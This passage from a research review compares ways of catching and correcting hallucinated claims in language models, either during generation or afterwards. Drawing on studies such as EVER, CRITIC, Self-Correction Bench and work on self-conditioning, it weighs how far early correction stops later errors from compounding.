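Suppose Edda Marlow's biography falsely calls her a novelist in one sentence and names her two supposed novels in the next, so $D$ is 2. With a checker that catches half of all false claims, correcting during writing leaves an average of 0.5 fewer false claims than correcting afterwards. With a checker that catches 90%, the advantage falls to 0.18. A perfect checker removes every error whether it is used during writing or afterwards. The advantage also shrinks if the model makes new errors after the repair. If facts exhaustion explains most later errors, $D$ is close to zero and correcting during writing has little advantage.

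Waiting may also help. Huang notes that a complete draft contains more relationships that can help a search, but also more unsupported assumptions. For example, a checker that has read about Marlow's years in Lisbon may find the right Marlow more easily.

### The first systems to correct while writing

The practice of correcting a model's claims during writing dates from 2023. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-3.5 write articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each by hand. The next sentence was usually hallucinated if the article already contained a hallucinated sentence, and usually correct if it didn't.

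They present this as evidence that hallucination causes further hallucination, but hard topics could also explain it. They drew their topics from long Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure ones, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

One system searches the web to check names, dates and other details to which the model gave a low probability. If a detail seems to be false, the system repairs the sentence and the model continues from the repaired text. This lowered the share of hallucinated sentences from 47.4% to 14.5%.

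Varshney and colleagues note that their tools would also work on a finished draft, but they argue for correcting during writing without testing the alternative. Their separate tests of each tool allow a rough estimate of how well correcting afterwards would work. The web check flagged about 86% of hallucinated sentences, and the repair fixed 57.6% of those correctly flagged. It introduced errors into about 3% of the sentences flagged by mistake. Applied to a finished draft, these rates would lower the share of hallucinated sentences from 47.4% to about 25%. The system that corrected during writing reached 14.5%, so up to 10 percentage points of the improvement might come from earlier repairs preventing errors in later sentences.

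That would be a substantial effect, but removing false claims might not be the cause. Each repair also adds a fact from the web, which can help the model write the next sentence. The system can also put the search results into the prompt, which would improve later sentences even if errors never spread.

### How EVER checks a sentence

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, built a similar system and compared it with methods that revise finished drafts. The same language model writes the text and, following a series of prompts, checks it:

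1. The model writes one sentence, such as "Edda Marlow was a novelist who wrote *The Tin Harbour*."
2. It lists the details that can be checked, here the profession and the title.
3. It turns each detail into a yes-or-no question, such as "Was Edda Marlow a novelist?"
4. It answers each question with "True", "False" or "Not Enough Information", using either its own memory or search results.
5. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model corrects it. If there is no evidence either way, the model rewrites the whole sentence.
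6. It checks the new sentence again. In a biography, it marks anything that still lacks evidence as "not sure", then writes the next sentence.

EVER checks a sentence only once it is complete, which in this example is too late to prevent the false title. It has to find and correct the title as well as the profession, and it can prevent dependent errors only in later sentences.

### Comparisons on biographies

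Kang and colleagues compared EVER with two methods that revise finished text, using the 183 people from *FACTSCORE* and an automatic version of its measure of factual precision. In Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions about it, answers them separately and then revises the draft. RARR, by Gao and colleagues (2022), searches the web for evidence about the claims in a text and edits the unsupported ones, changing as little as possible.

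| Model | Evidence | Unrevised | Revised afterwards | EVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | Model's memory | 55.9% | 71.4% (Chain-of-Verification) | 72.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Web search | 36.8% | 37.8% (RARR) | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | Web search | 40.3% | 41.5% (RARR) | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Web search | 71.8% | 74.3% (RARR) | 94.5% |

The comparison with Chain-of-Verification comes closer to testing the effect of timing, since both methods relied on the same model's stored knowledge. But EVER's lead was only 1.5 points, and Kang and colleagues copied the figures for Chain-of-Verification and the unrevised text from Dhuliawala and colleagues' paper. Differences in the prompts or scoring could easily produce a gap of that size. In another test, EVER's own score with GPT-3.5 Turbo did not improve steadily as the researchers allowed more rounds of correction, varying between 93.8% and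 95.2%.

The 39-point gap between EVER and RARR on Llama 2 7B is far too large to be noise, and most of it must come from how well the two systems found and repaired false claims rather than from when they did so. About 63% of the claims in the unrevised biographies were unsupported. A competent reviser could have fixed many of them in the finished text, whatever had caused them, but RARR raised precision by only one point. If EVER's checks had been equally ineffective, it would have corrected almost nothing during writing and so prevented almost no later errors.

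RARR may have done badly partly because it was built around GPT-3, a much larger model than Llama 2 7B. It is also designed to edit cautiously. In a test Huang describes, RARR and another reviser, EFEC, received the same evidence for the same drafts. On one set of questions, EFEC improved the drafts' support from sources by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but RARR preserved the original meaning in 90% of cases and EFEC in 16%. EVER rewrites any sentence for which it finds no evidence, so it can raise precision by dropping claims that RARR would tend to keep.

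Access to evidence could account for all of EVER's improvement on Llama 2 7B, based on two other results from Kang and colleagues. When EVER checked the model's sentences against the model's own memory instead of search results, precision was 46.7% rather than 76.9%, although the corrections came at the same moments. When the researchers gave the model search results before it wrote and made no corrections, precision was 79.4%.

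### Questions that take several steps

The timing of a correction should matter more when each step of an answer depends on the one before, as in the HotpotQA question set. One question asks for the headquarters of the mortgage company that Dan Gilbert founded. A model that names the wrong company will probably name the wrong city too.

Kang and colleagues compared EVER on these questions with CRITIC, a system from Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023). CRITIC has a model write its full reasoning and answer, then search Google for evidence, criticize what it wrote and correct it, for up to three rounds. EVER's answers matched the correct one exactly in 42.3% of cases, against 40.3% for CRITIC. On F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, EVER scored 58.1 and CRITIC 52.9. Kang and colleagues think CRITIC did worse because it corrects the chain of reasoning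 as a whole and so can't stop errors from snowballing.

CRITIC's figures again come from the other team's paper, and the two teams used different samples of 500 questions. With samples of that size, a two-point difference in exact matches could easily be due to chance. The model's F1 score before any correction also differed, at 42.8 in CRITIC's test and 46.8 in EVER's. CRITIC added 10.1 points and EVER 11.3, so the gains differ by about one point, while the final scores differ by about five.

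The evidence also differed. Gou and colleagues gave CRITIC at most 400 characters from the top page of each search. Without search, CRITIC raised exact matches only from 32.7% to 33.1%.

Varshney and colleagues also tested their system on 50 HotpotQA questions. GPT-3.5 got 38% wrong when given the results of one web search for the whole question, and 26% wrong when the system checked and repaired each step. This fits the snowballing account, but the system could also run a new search for each step, so it had better evidence.

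### A comparison with the same checker

A later study, *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025), removed several of these differences. It used the same checker, a specially trained Mistral 7B, and the same reviser, GPT-4o, for both methods. In the sentence-by-sentence method, GPT-4o rewrote each sentence that the checker flagged. In the other method, it rewrote the whole answer if the checker had flagged any part of it.

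The two methods produced answers of almost identical quality. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B's score for factual correctness rose from 23.7 to 29.4 with either method, and Mistral 7B's rose from 20.7 to 29.6. The score for answers that GPT-4o had written itself fell from 34.8 to 29.4 with one method and 29.6 with the other. Ko and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had changed things that were already right.

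Ko and colleagues did not test whether correcting an error during writing stops it from snowballing. They cut finished answers into sentences and passed them to the checker one at a time. The number of tokens checked was exactly the number in the original answers, so the original model apparently never continued from a corrected sentence. It would have to do so for a correction to prevent later errors. The experiment compared two ways of revising a finished draft. They worked equally well, but the sentence-by-sentence method was about twice as fast.

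Ko and colleagues credit this efficiency to stopping errors from spreading. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had less to rewrite. For Mistral 7B's answers to ASQA questions without source passages, it had about 69 tokens to rewrite per answer instead of 114. Ko and colleagues also report that in 26% of the incorrect answers on ASQA, and 49% on a second set of questions, every sentence from the first false one to the end was false. An answer whose only false sentence is the last one also counts, so these figures don't show how often one error led to another.

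No published comparison appears to isolate the effect of when a correction is made, in either current or older models. Only five of the 116 works in Huang's November 2026 review are mainly about revising claims, and none of those five is from 2025 or 2026. The review focuses on changes to a model's internal activations, so it may have missed some studies of revision.

Recent papers disagree about what limits correction. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that even a system that goes back as soon as it detects a false token acts too late, and that it is better to keep the model from starting on the error. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), which is about revising finished text, names two main weaknesses of existing methods: they often use the same model to write and to check, and they often depend on a single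 source of evidence. Both weaknesses would equally affect a system that corrects during writing, and the results for EVER and CRITIC suggest that they matter more than timing.

### How to test timing alone

A fair test would use the same checker, the same evidence and the same number of checks, and change only when the corrections are made. A model would first write a set of answers without correction. For the version corrected afterwards, the checker would go through each finished answer sentence by sentence and repair what it flagged. For the version corrected during writing, the researchers would keep the same answer up to the first flagged sentence, make the same repair there, delete everything after it and let the model continue, checking each new sentence in the same way.

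Only the checker should see the search results, because a model that can read them will write better sentences whether or not errors spread. Huang also recommends giving competing methods equal budgets of tokens or time, since a system that can return to an error has more chances to fix it than one that writes in a single pass. The researchers should include every answer, even those with no errors after the first, to avoid the selection problem in *From Architecture to Output*. People who don't know which version they are reading should do the final scoring. They should count true claims as well as false ones, in case one method produces less text.

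Biographies would be a poor choice for this test. Zhao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o imply that, on average, perhaps 0.5 false claims per biography depend on an earlier one. With a checker that catches half of all errors, correcting during writing would leave about 0.14 fewer false claims in a text of some 60 claims than correcting afterwards. Detecting a difference that small would probably take thousands of biographies. Questions like those in HotpotQA would be a better choice, because a wrong first step can make every later step wrong.

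## Stopping, replacing or openly correcting the flagged claim

Besides ending the answer or replacing the flagged claim with a sourced fact, a system can delete the claim and let the model write something else, or leave it standing and add a correction. Each response gives the model a different prefix. Suppose a detector flags "novelist" in Edda Marlow's biography as soon as the model has written it:

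| Response | Text from which the model continues |
|---|---|
| Halting | None, because the answer ends at "novelist" |
| Deleting and rewriting | Edda Marlow was born in Bristol in 1868. She was a |
| Replacing | Edda Marlow was born in Bristol in 1868. She was a mapmaker |
| Correcting openly | Edda Marlow was born in Bristol in 1868. She was a novelist. Correction: she was a mapmaker. |

Only an open correction leaves the false word where it can still influence later text. No published study appears to compare all four approaches on the same answers, so the evidence for each comes from different tasks.

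### What halting costs

When Zhao and colleagues planted a false first sentence in biographies, GPT-4o wrote another 58.6 facts on average, with a precision of 91.17%. Stopping after the first sentence would have avoided roughly 5 false facts but lost roughly 53 true ones.

Repairing the sentence would have kept the true facts, but the text after the original opening had no fewer false claims. The only benefit would have been the corrected sentence.

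Halting would therefore suit only a reader who minds one false fact more than ten missing true ones. Where the text is less reliable, halting loses fewer true facts for each false one it avoids. In the biographies Qwen3-32B wrote for Chakrabarti's study, about 45% of claims near the end were unsupported, so stopping there would lose little more than one supported claim for each unsupported one avoided.

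Stopping discards less text when the answer is short. Obeso and colleagues tested this approach on SimpleQA's short questions. Their system stopped as soon as the detector's score for any token passed a threshold, then notified the user that it would not answer. As they lowered the threshold, the system attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. That share can rise even when the system discards correct answers, which is why Huang argues for measuring factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately.

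A model can also learn to stop by itself. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes training a model on answers that contain only what it could already produce reliably. The researchers removed the other parts or replaced them with "Unsure from here". A model trained this way can leave out one doubtful detail and continue, so the reader should lose less information than if the model dropped the rest of the answer.

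### Deleting the claim and writing on

Deleting a false claim may not be enough, because a model that always picks the most likely token will write the same word again from the same prefix. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a system that prevents such repeats in image descriptions. When its checker flags an object as absent from the picture, the system deletes the object's name and everything after it, bars the name and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. Flagging more objects removes more invented ones but also more ones that are in the picture.

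A model barred from using a word may replace it with another wrong one. If "novelist" and its synonyms are barred, a model that doesn't know Marlow's profession might call her a painter. In *From Architecture to Output*, a different false fact worked about as well as the correct one. On questions the model can't answer, barring the original word might therefore prevent as many later errors as correcting the claim, though the first claim would still be false. Nobody appears to have tested this in factual text.

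When the detector is wrong, rewriting can also turn a correct answer into a false one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, measured this risk in Qwen3-8B, which often writes several solutions to a problem in a row. They took solutions that had reached the right answer, cut each one off at various points, and had the model write 100 new endings from each point. Fewer than 1% of the new endings to first solutions gave a wrong answer, compared with an average of about 18% for second, third and fourth solutions. The risk was similar wherever they made the cut, so it seems to depend on how secure the model's reasoning was.

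### Replacing it with a sourced fact

The overall benefit of repair depends on how often answers contain an error worth repairing. In *From Architecture to Output*, 111 of 600 answers (18.5%) qualified for the experiment, and inserting the correct fact removed an average of 0.95 later false claims from each qualifying answer.

The researchers marked the first errors by hand. Suppose instead that a detector catches 60% of them, which is an assumed figure. The saving is then

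$$0.60 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

later false claims per affected answer, and

$$0.185 \times 0.57 \approx 0.11$$

per answer overall, or about one for every nine or ten answers. The repaired claims themselves add another 0.11 per answer (0.185 × 0.60). So about half of the total benefit comes from correcting the flagged claim, and this half doesn't depend on whether errors spread.

The estimate of 0.11 later claims is probably too high for ordinary use, because the questions were unusually hard and some of the drop may come from rewriting alone. The calculation also ignores false alarms and assumes that the system always finds the right fact. (One detail works in the other direction. A length limit cut off 47 of Qwen's answers while it was still reasoning, and without those the share of affected answers is 20%.)

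A wrong source could do serious harm. In the other experiment in *From Architecture to Output*, the researchers put a false statement into a 31-line text and asked models about it. Transformers with at least 410 million parameters repeated it at least 93% of the time, even when they had answered correctly without the text. All the models were small, and the prompt told them to answer only from the text, which partly explains the result. Still, a repair system relies on the same tendency to accept what is in the prefix.

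### When the flagged claim is not the first error

A detector that misses the first false claim may flag a follow-on error instead. Marlow's biography has four false claims. If a detector catches each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it will flag at least one of them 97% of the time. In about 38% of those cases, it will have missed the first, "novelist", and flagged a title or the year of death. This share is smaller if follow-on errors are harder to detect than first ones, as Chakrabarti found for semantic entropy.

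If the system flags *The Tin Harbour*, deleting the title leaves "novelist" in the prefix, and the model will probably invent another novel. Replacing the title also fails, because Marlow wrote no novels and a search can't find a correct title. The system would have to go back and correct the profession, "novelist".

Jiang and colleagues tested the same situation in mathematical and scientific reasoning. They used a language model as a judge to trace each error to the earlier one that had probably led to it, and its links mostly agreed with those of human experts. They then corrected a later error but left the earlier error that had probably led to it in place. In 84% of cases, Qwen3-8B soon made at least one new error that the judge traced to the uncorrected one. They don't report how often new errors followed when they had corrected the earlier error as well.

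A second test did make that comparison. It started at a point where an error had already led to others, and the model continued from copies of the same state, once with the original error corrected and once without. Correcting it cut the average number of errors per group of linked errors to 42% of the uncorrected figure. Because the model wrote a new continuation both times, rewriting alone can't explain the difference, though it might explain the one in *From Architecture to Output*. The measure may exaggerate the benefit, because removing the error that links a group could split it into smaller groups, which would lower the average even if the total number of errors stayed the same. The test also didn't include a wrong correction.

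When a repair doesn't work, a system can go further back in case it missed an earlier error. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) applies this to computer programs, using a system that checks the program after each statement. The system first returns to the place where the program failed. If two attempts in a row fail there, it uses the model's uncertainty to choose where to start again. The system can tell whether a repair worked by running the program, but it couldn't check a biography this way.

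### Do models correct errors that remain visible?

An open correction would be easy if the model noticed its own errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error in their own text as readily as the same error in a user's message. For example, the false statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared either at the end of the user's question or as the beginning of the model's answer. The test set had 286 very easy questions, 1,313 word problems with an inserted mistake, and 448 mathematics problems with real mistakes from other models' solutions. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

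$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's text})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in a user's text but 20% of the same errors in its own text, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

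Training data seems to explain much of this. Words such as "Wait" and "However" are rare in ordinary collections of model answers but common in the data for reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. With this addition, Qwen3-14B in its ordinary mode rose from 11.7% correct answers to 86.8%, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached in its reasoning mode.

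The position of the error may explain some of the difference. A model always replies to an error in a user's message, but it can stop right after making its own error, such as "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears.

Stopping early doesn't seem to fully explain why models rarely take back wrong answers. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They selected wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the person separately, then let the model continue writing after each one. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B often stopped right after its answer, but Qwen2.5-7B almost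 always kept writing and still took back only 11% of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 3% on the other.

Yang and Jia traced this to the models' internal activations, which often represented a false answer as true while the models were writing it. When they pushed the activations towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. The method would therefore need a reliable way to detect which answers are false.

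Tsui's main results also involve errors that the researcher or another model had introduced. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected themselves, even when Tsui presented those errors in a user's message. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested rejected their own false claims far more often, perhaps because a question about one claim shows the model where to look. For most natural errors, a system probably has to state the correct fact and can't rely on asking the model to look again.

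### Telling the model that earlier text is wrong

A model may identify a text as wrong and still follow it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems along with a wrong solution and told them to check it before writing their own. Most of the open models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on mathematics than they did without the wrong solution. With one wrong solution in the prompt, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 4.

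Labeling the solution as wrong and warning the models not to copy the answer did not remove the effect on most tasks. On a number puzzle, the models' new attempts still resembled the rejected one. The exception was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A clear correction may therefore work better in factual text, but ruling out one of four options also makes a question easier.

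Cheng and colleagues then compared two ways of cleaning up the wrong solution before the model used it. The model either revised the solution, or first wrote a plan of its own and kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. These are two of their results for accuracy:

| Model and questions | No earlier solution | Wrong solution left in | Revised | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, science | 57.6% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
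| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics | 58.6% | 42.3% | 62.2% | 45.8% |

Filtering worked more consistently across all the models and tasks, though not in every case, as the second row shows. This gives some support to deleting false text rather than leaving it in view. However, the wrong solutions came from a selected group of models and were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a correction halfway through its own answer.

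Jiang and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning with a message pointing out an error from the first fifth of the text. When the message came during Qwen3-8B's first solution, the model corrected the error 67% of the time. In most of the other cases, it changed the wording but continued with the same faulty logic. When the message came after the first solution, these false corrections rose to 64% and refusals to 31%, while real corrections fell to about 5%. This suggests that an open correction should come early, although by the later solutions the model had also reached an answer that it could defend.

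The nearest example in factual text is the system in *Features as Rewards*. It reduced hallucinations overall, but that result doesn't show whether silently replacing the flagged claims would have led to fewer errors afterwards.

### Reflection that defends the error

Some systems ask the model to work out what went wrong and try again. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, argues that this often fails because a model that reflects in free text makes up reasons for its early mistake. Zhou takes this explanation from Zhang and colleagues and does not measure how often models do this. Zhou tests a proposed remedy that forces the model to name the first serious error and assign it to one of five categories.

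Qwen3-8B answered 100 HotpotQA questions, with up to five attempts at each. It got 50 right with free reflection and 38 with the forced format. It solved 11 questions only with the forced format and 23 only with free reflection, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also favored free reflection, since 55 of the questions were chosen because the model had solved them before with that method.

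Of the model's 100 first diagnoses, 96 identified the format of its answer as the problem, rather than a missing fact or a faulty inference. Some of these may have been right, since Zhou also writes that the evaluation relied on exact wording. Zhou thinks the strict format used up effort that the model needed for reasoning, but, as *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out, the study didn't measure that either. The study does show that a model told to find its first error may not be able to. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that reason about images, which rarely corrected themselves even when prompted to reflect.

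### A correction can spoil a right answer

Tsui added "Wait" only after known errors, so that test couldn't show what the word does to correct text. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried similar prompts on all the solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to 1,319 mathematical word problems. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" just before the final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. Inserting only the word "Step", which led the model to add another step of reasoning, lowered it by 1.6 points.

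They then intervened only when a detector predicted from the model's activations that the answer would be wrong, which happened on 12.3% of the problems. "Wait" still lowered accuracy, by 0.7 points, but "Step" now raised it by 0.9. The added step fixed 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the detector flagged, but it also turned 14 correct solutions into wrong ones.

The percentages imply that the detector flagged about 72 correct solutions, so the intervention fixed 29% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19% of the correct ones. At those rates, at least 40% of the flagged solutions must be wrong for the intervention to fix more solutions than it spoils. In this test, about 56% were. The intervention asked for more reasoning rather than correcting a particular claim, so a system that inserts a sourced fact could have quite different rates. Its designers would need to measure both rates before choosing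 a threshold for the detector.

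## When models recover without being corrected

Correcting a false claim prevents few later errors if the model would have dropped the claim anyway. For instance, when Zhao and colleagues inserted a wrong city into a radio host's biography, GPT-4o went back to the right one in the next sentence. How often models recover like this depends on the type of model and whether anything in the prompt shows the right answer.

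*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* found an early sign of recovery. Quality fell when a model continued its own text instead of genuine text, but the loss was limited and did not grow with longer prefixes. It should have grown if every mistake made the next more likely. However, the study measured the quality, diversity and consistency of the writing, and a fluent continuation of a false biography could score well on all three.

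### A running total with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used simple arithmetic to test whether a model's past errors lead to new ones. The prompt listed 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, they gave the model one word. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The task requires no remembered facts and no planning.

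All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but none of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this part of the study went long without a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of $p$ per turn has a $p^t$ chance of completing $t$ turns without a mistake, so at 99% accuracy that chance would take 69 turns to fall to half.

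The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make all the later turns count as wrong.

The fall in accuracy had two possible causes. Models may do worse with a longer prefix whatever it contains, or they may be self-conditioning, meaning that their earlier errors in the prefix make them more likely to err again. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones, varied the share of wrong totals in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the prepared replies contain no errors, length is the cause. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is due to self-conditioning.

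They found both effects. Larger models coped better with length, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors rose, so size didn't prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from examples in the prompt by continuing the pattern they find there, and larger models are better at this, even when the pattern is a history full of wrong totals.

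In this experiment, an error-free history comes closest to perfect early correction, because it is the history a model would have if a system fixed every wrong total immediately. For the largest models without a reasoning phase, such a system would prevent nearly all later mistakes up to turn 100.

However, that result is about correcting every error, not only the first. After 99 turns, correcting one total changes the share of wrong replies by about one percentage point. If the damage depends on that share, correcting the first error does little for later turns unless it had already led to several others.

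Arithmetic with supplied numbers is also very different from recalling facts, because a model that has written a wrong total still has the whole list in its context and can get the next step right. After calling Edda Marlow a novelist, a model may have nothing to check the claim against.

Some evidence suggests the same pattern holds for facts, though it comes only from an old model and trivial questions. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 chose between answers such as red or blue for the color of apples, after a history in which all its earlier answers were false. It rarely chose wrong after one or two false answers, but after ten it did so about 70% of the time under most prompts.

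Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using other researchers' descriptions of failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures are rough at best, because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because the original cause is still there.

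### Why the reasoning models did not self-condition

When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each reply, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were.

They offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, weakens its habit of continuing the text in the likeliest way. The other is that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers at all, which suggests that they added up the numbers again from the start. (It isn't clear how the scoring treated this, since a total that is right would not follow from a false one before it.)

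If so, the models recovered by working out the answer again from data in the prompt. Reworking the answer would also help with a long calculation or a question about a document, but much less with an obscure biography, where the model would have to search the same incomplete memory that produced the first error. Qwen3.6-27B reasons at length, but in *From Architecture to Output* it still built false claims on its own wrong answers.

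Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning in tests with Gemma3. However, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so the researchers had to generate that reasoning with a program. It included the planted mistakes, which meant the models saw faulty working as well as wrong totals.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't require anyone to know which totals are wrong. In one, they told the model to check its previous total at every turn, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks added so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

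The other remedy was to keep only the most recent turns in the history. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept fewer turns. This fits self-conditioning, although a shorter history also removes the problem of length. Dropping earlier turns works here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. If a model writing a biography lost its first paragraph, it might repeat or contradict what it had written there.

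The test of reasoning models with planted errors covered only the Qwen3 family. For stronger models, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. To be right that often, GPT-5 could leave only about one mistake uncorrected in every 10,000 additions. The result doesn't show whether it made almost no mistakes or made some and fixed them. Newer models have since replaced all three.

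### A single wrong number

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted one error. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, processed a ledger one record at a time and had to begin each line with the number of records so far. This was so easy that the model made no counting errors in 20 runs of 400 steps.

At around step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's latest line to a number 10 too high, then let the model continue without help. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later.

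Those later lines would count as correct under the measure Sinha and colleagues used, since each adds one to the line before. Self-conditioning is a rise in the rate of new mistakes, while Serval's model inherited one mistake and made no others. The later counts are still false, though, and all of them depend on the first. Ages calculated from a wrong year of birth in a biography would be errors of this kind.

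The experiment also suggests that silent repair would work well in such cases. One edited number in the prefix determined all the counts that followed, so changing a wrong number back to the right one should correct those counts. However, Serval tested only edits that replaced a right number with a wrong one.

Serval did test an open correction, a reminder of the correct count before every later message. With these reminders, the count became correct within two steps in all 20 runs.

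A further experiment compared a single reminder with repeated ones. To make the model lose count by itself, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. These are the results over 200 steps, with the same 20 sets of records each time:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
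| One reminder, after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| A reminder before every record | 0 | 0% |

The single reminder had no lasting effect in 6 of the 15 runs that went wrong. In 4 others, the count recovered and stayed right to the end, and in 4 it recovered but went wrong again. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge its effect.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of a single correction with repeated ones, and it partly supports the view that one is not enough. But the irrelevant text that caused the first error still appeared at every step, so the relapses may be new errors with the same cause. Besides correcting errors, the repeated reminder gave the model the right count before it could make another error, much as a prompt might supply the relevant facts for a biography.

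### Errors inside a chain of reasoning

The reasoning models in the running-total task could ignore their earlier answers, but a mistake in the reasoning they are still writing is harder to ignore because each new step builds on the ones before it.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how such mistakes persist. (Lu also led the study that inserted corrections into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.) They had three models answer nearly 10,000 multi-step questions and kept more than 8,000 of the resulting reasoning traces, which contained about 202,000 steps in total. Claude labeled whether each step itself contained something false or unsupported, and whether the reasoning up to that point still rested on an error.

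A reasoning trace can contain an error that doesn't affect later steps. If a model writes a wrong date and never uses it, the reasoning can continue as before. But if it picks the wrong person and then correctly looks up that person's birthplace, the second step is true, yet the reasoning still depends on the first error.

| Model | Steps with an error of their own | Steps where the reasoning rested on an error | Wrong final answers |
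|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 50.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 13.7% | 27.6% | 48.3% |

The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of a much larger reasoning model. It made far fewer errors per step, but at least half of the steps that followed from an error were sound in themselves. A detector that checks each step separately would not flag them.

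Training in reasoning also seems to have reduced faulty steps more than wrong answers. The share of faulty steps was about 65% lower than in the ordinary Llama model, while the share of wrong answers was only 34% lower. This comparison is approximate because the two models' traces differ in length and the researchers filtered them separately. It does show that a model trained to reason can still answer questions like these wrongly about half the time.

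Lu and colleagues don't report how often a trace recovered after going wrong, and their labels would not give a fair estimate. They told Claude whether the final answer was right, and every trace with a right answer had to end with the label for sound reasoning. They also discarded traces that relied on an error for five or more steps and then returned to sound reasoning through a false step. Discarding them is reasonable for training a detector, but it removes some of the lucky recoveries that a study of recovery would have to count.

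The researchers do describe recovery as slow. According to their detector, reasoning can go wrong quickly after an error but becomes sound again only after several correct steps in a row. If this is true of the models themselves, it is a good reason to correct errors early. But the researchers illustrate it with only a few traces, and the detector's training may have produced the pattern. One part of the training penalized the detector when its score for the whole trace was lower than its score for the current step, but not when it was higher. With this training, the whole-trace score will tend to rise quickly after an error and fall slowly after the reasoning recovers.

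### Errors carried across a conversation about a picture

In a conversation, a model's earlier answers become part of the prefix for its later ones. When the conversation is about a picture, the picture stays in the prompt, so the model can always check its earlier answers against it. Early models mostly failed to recover from their errors, although having the picture should make recovery easy.

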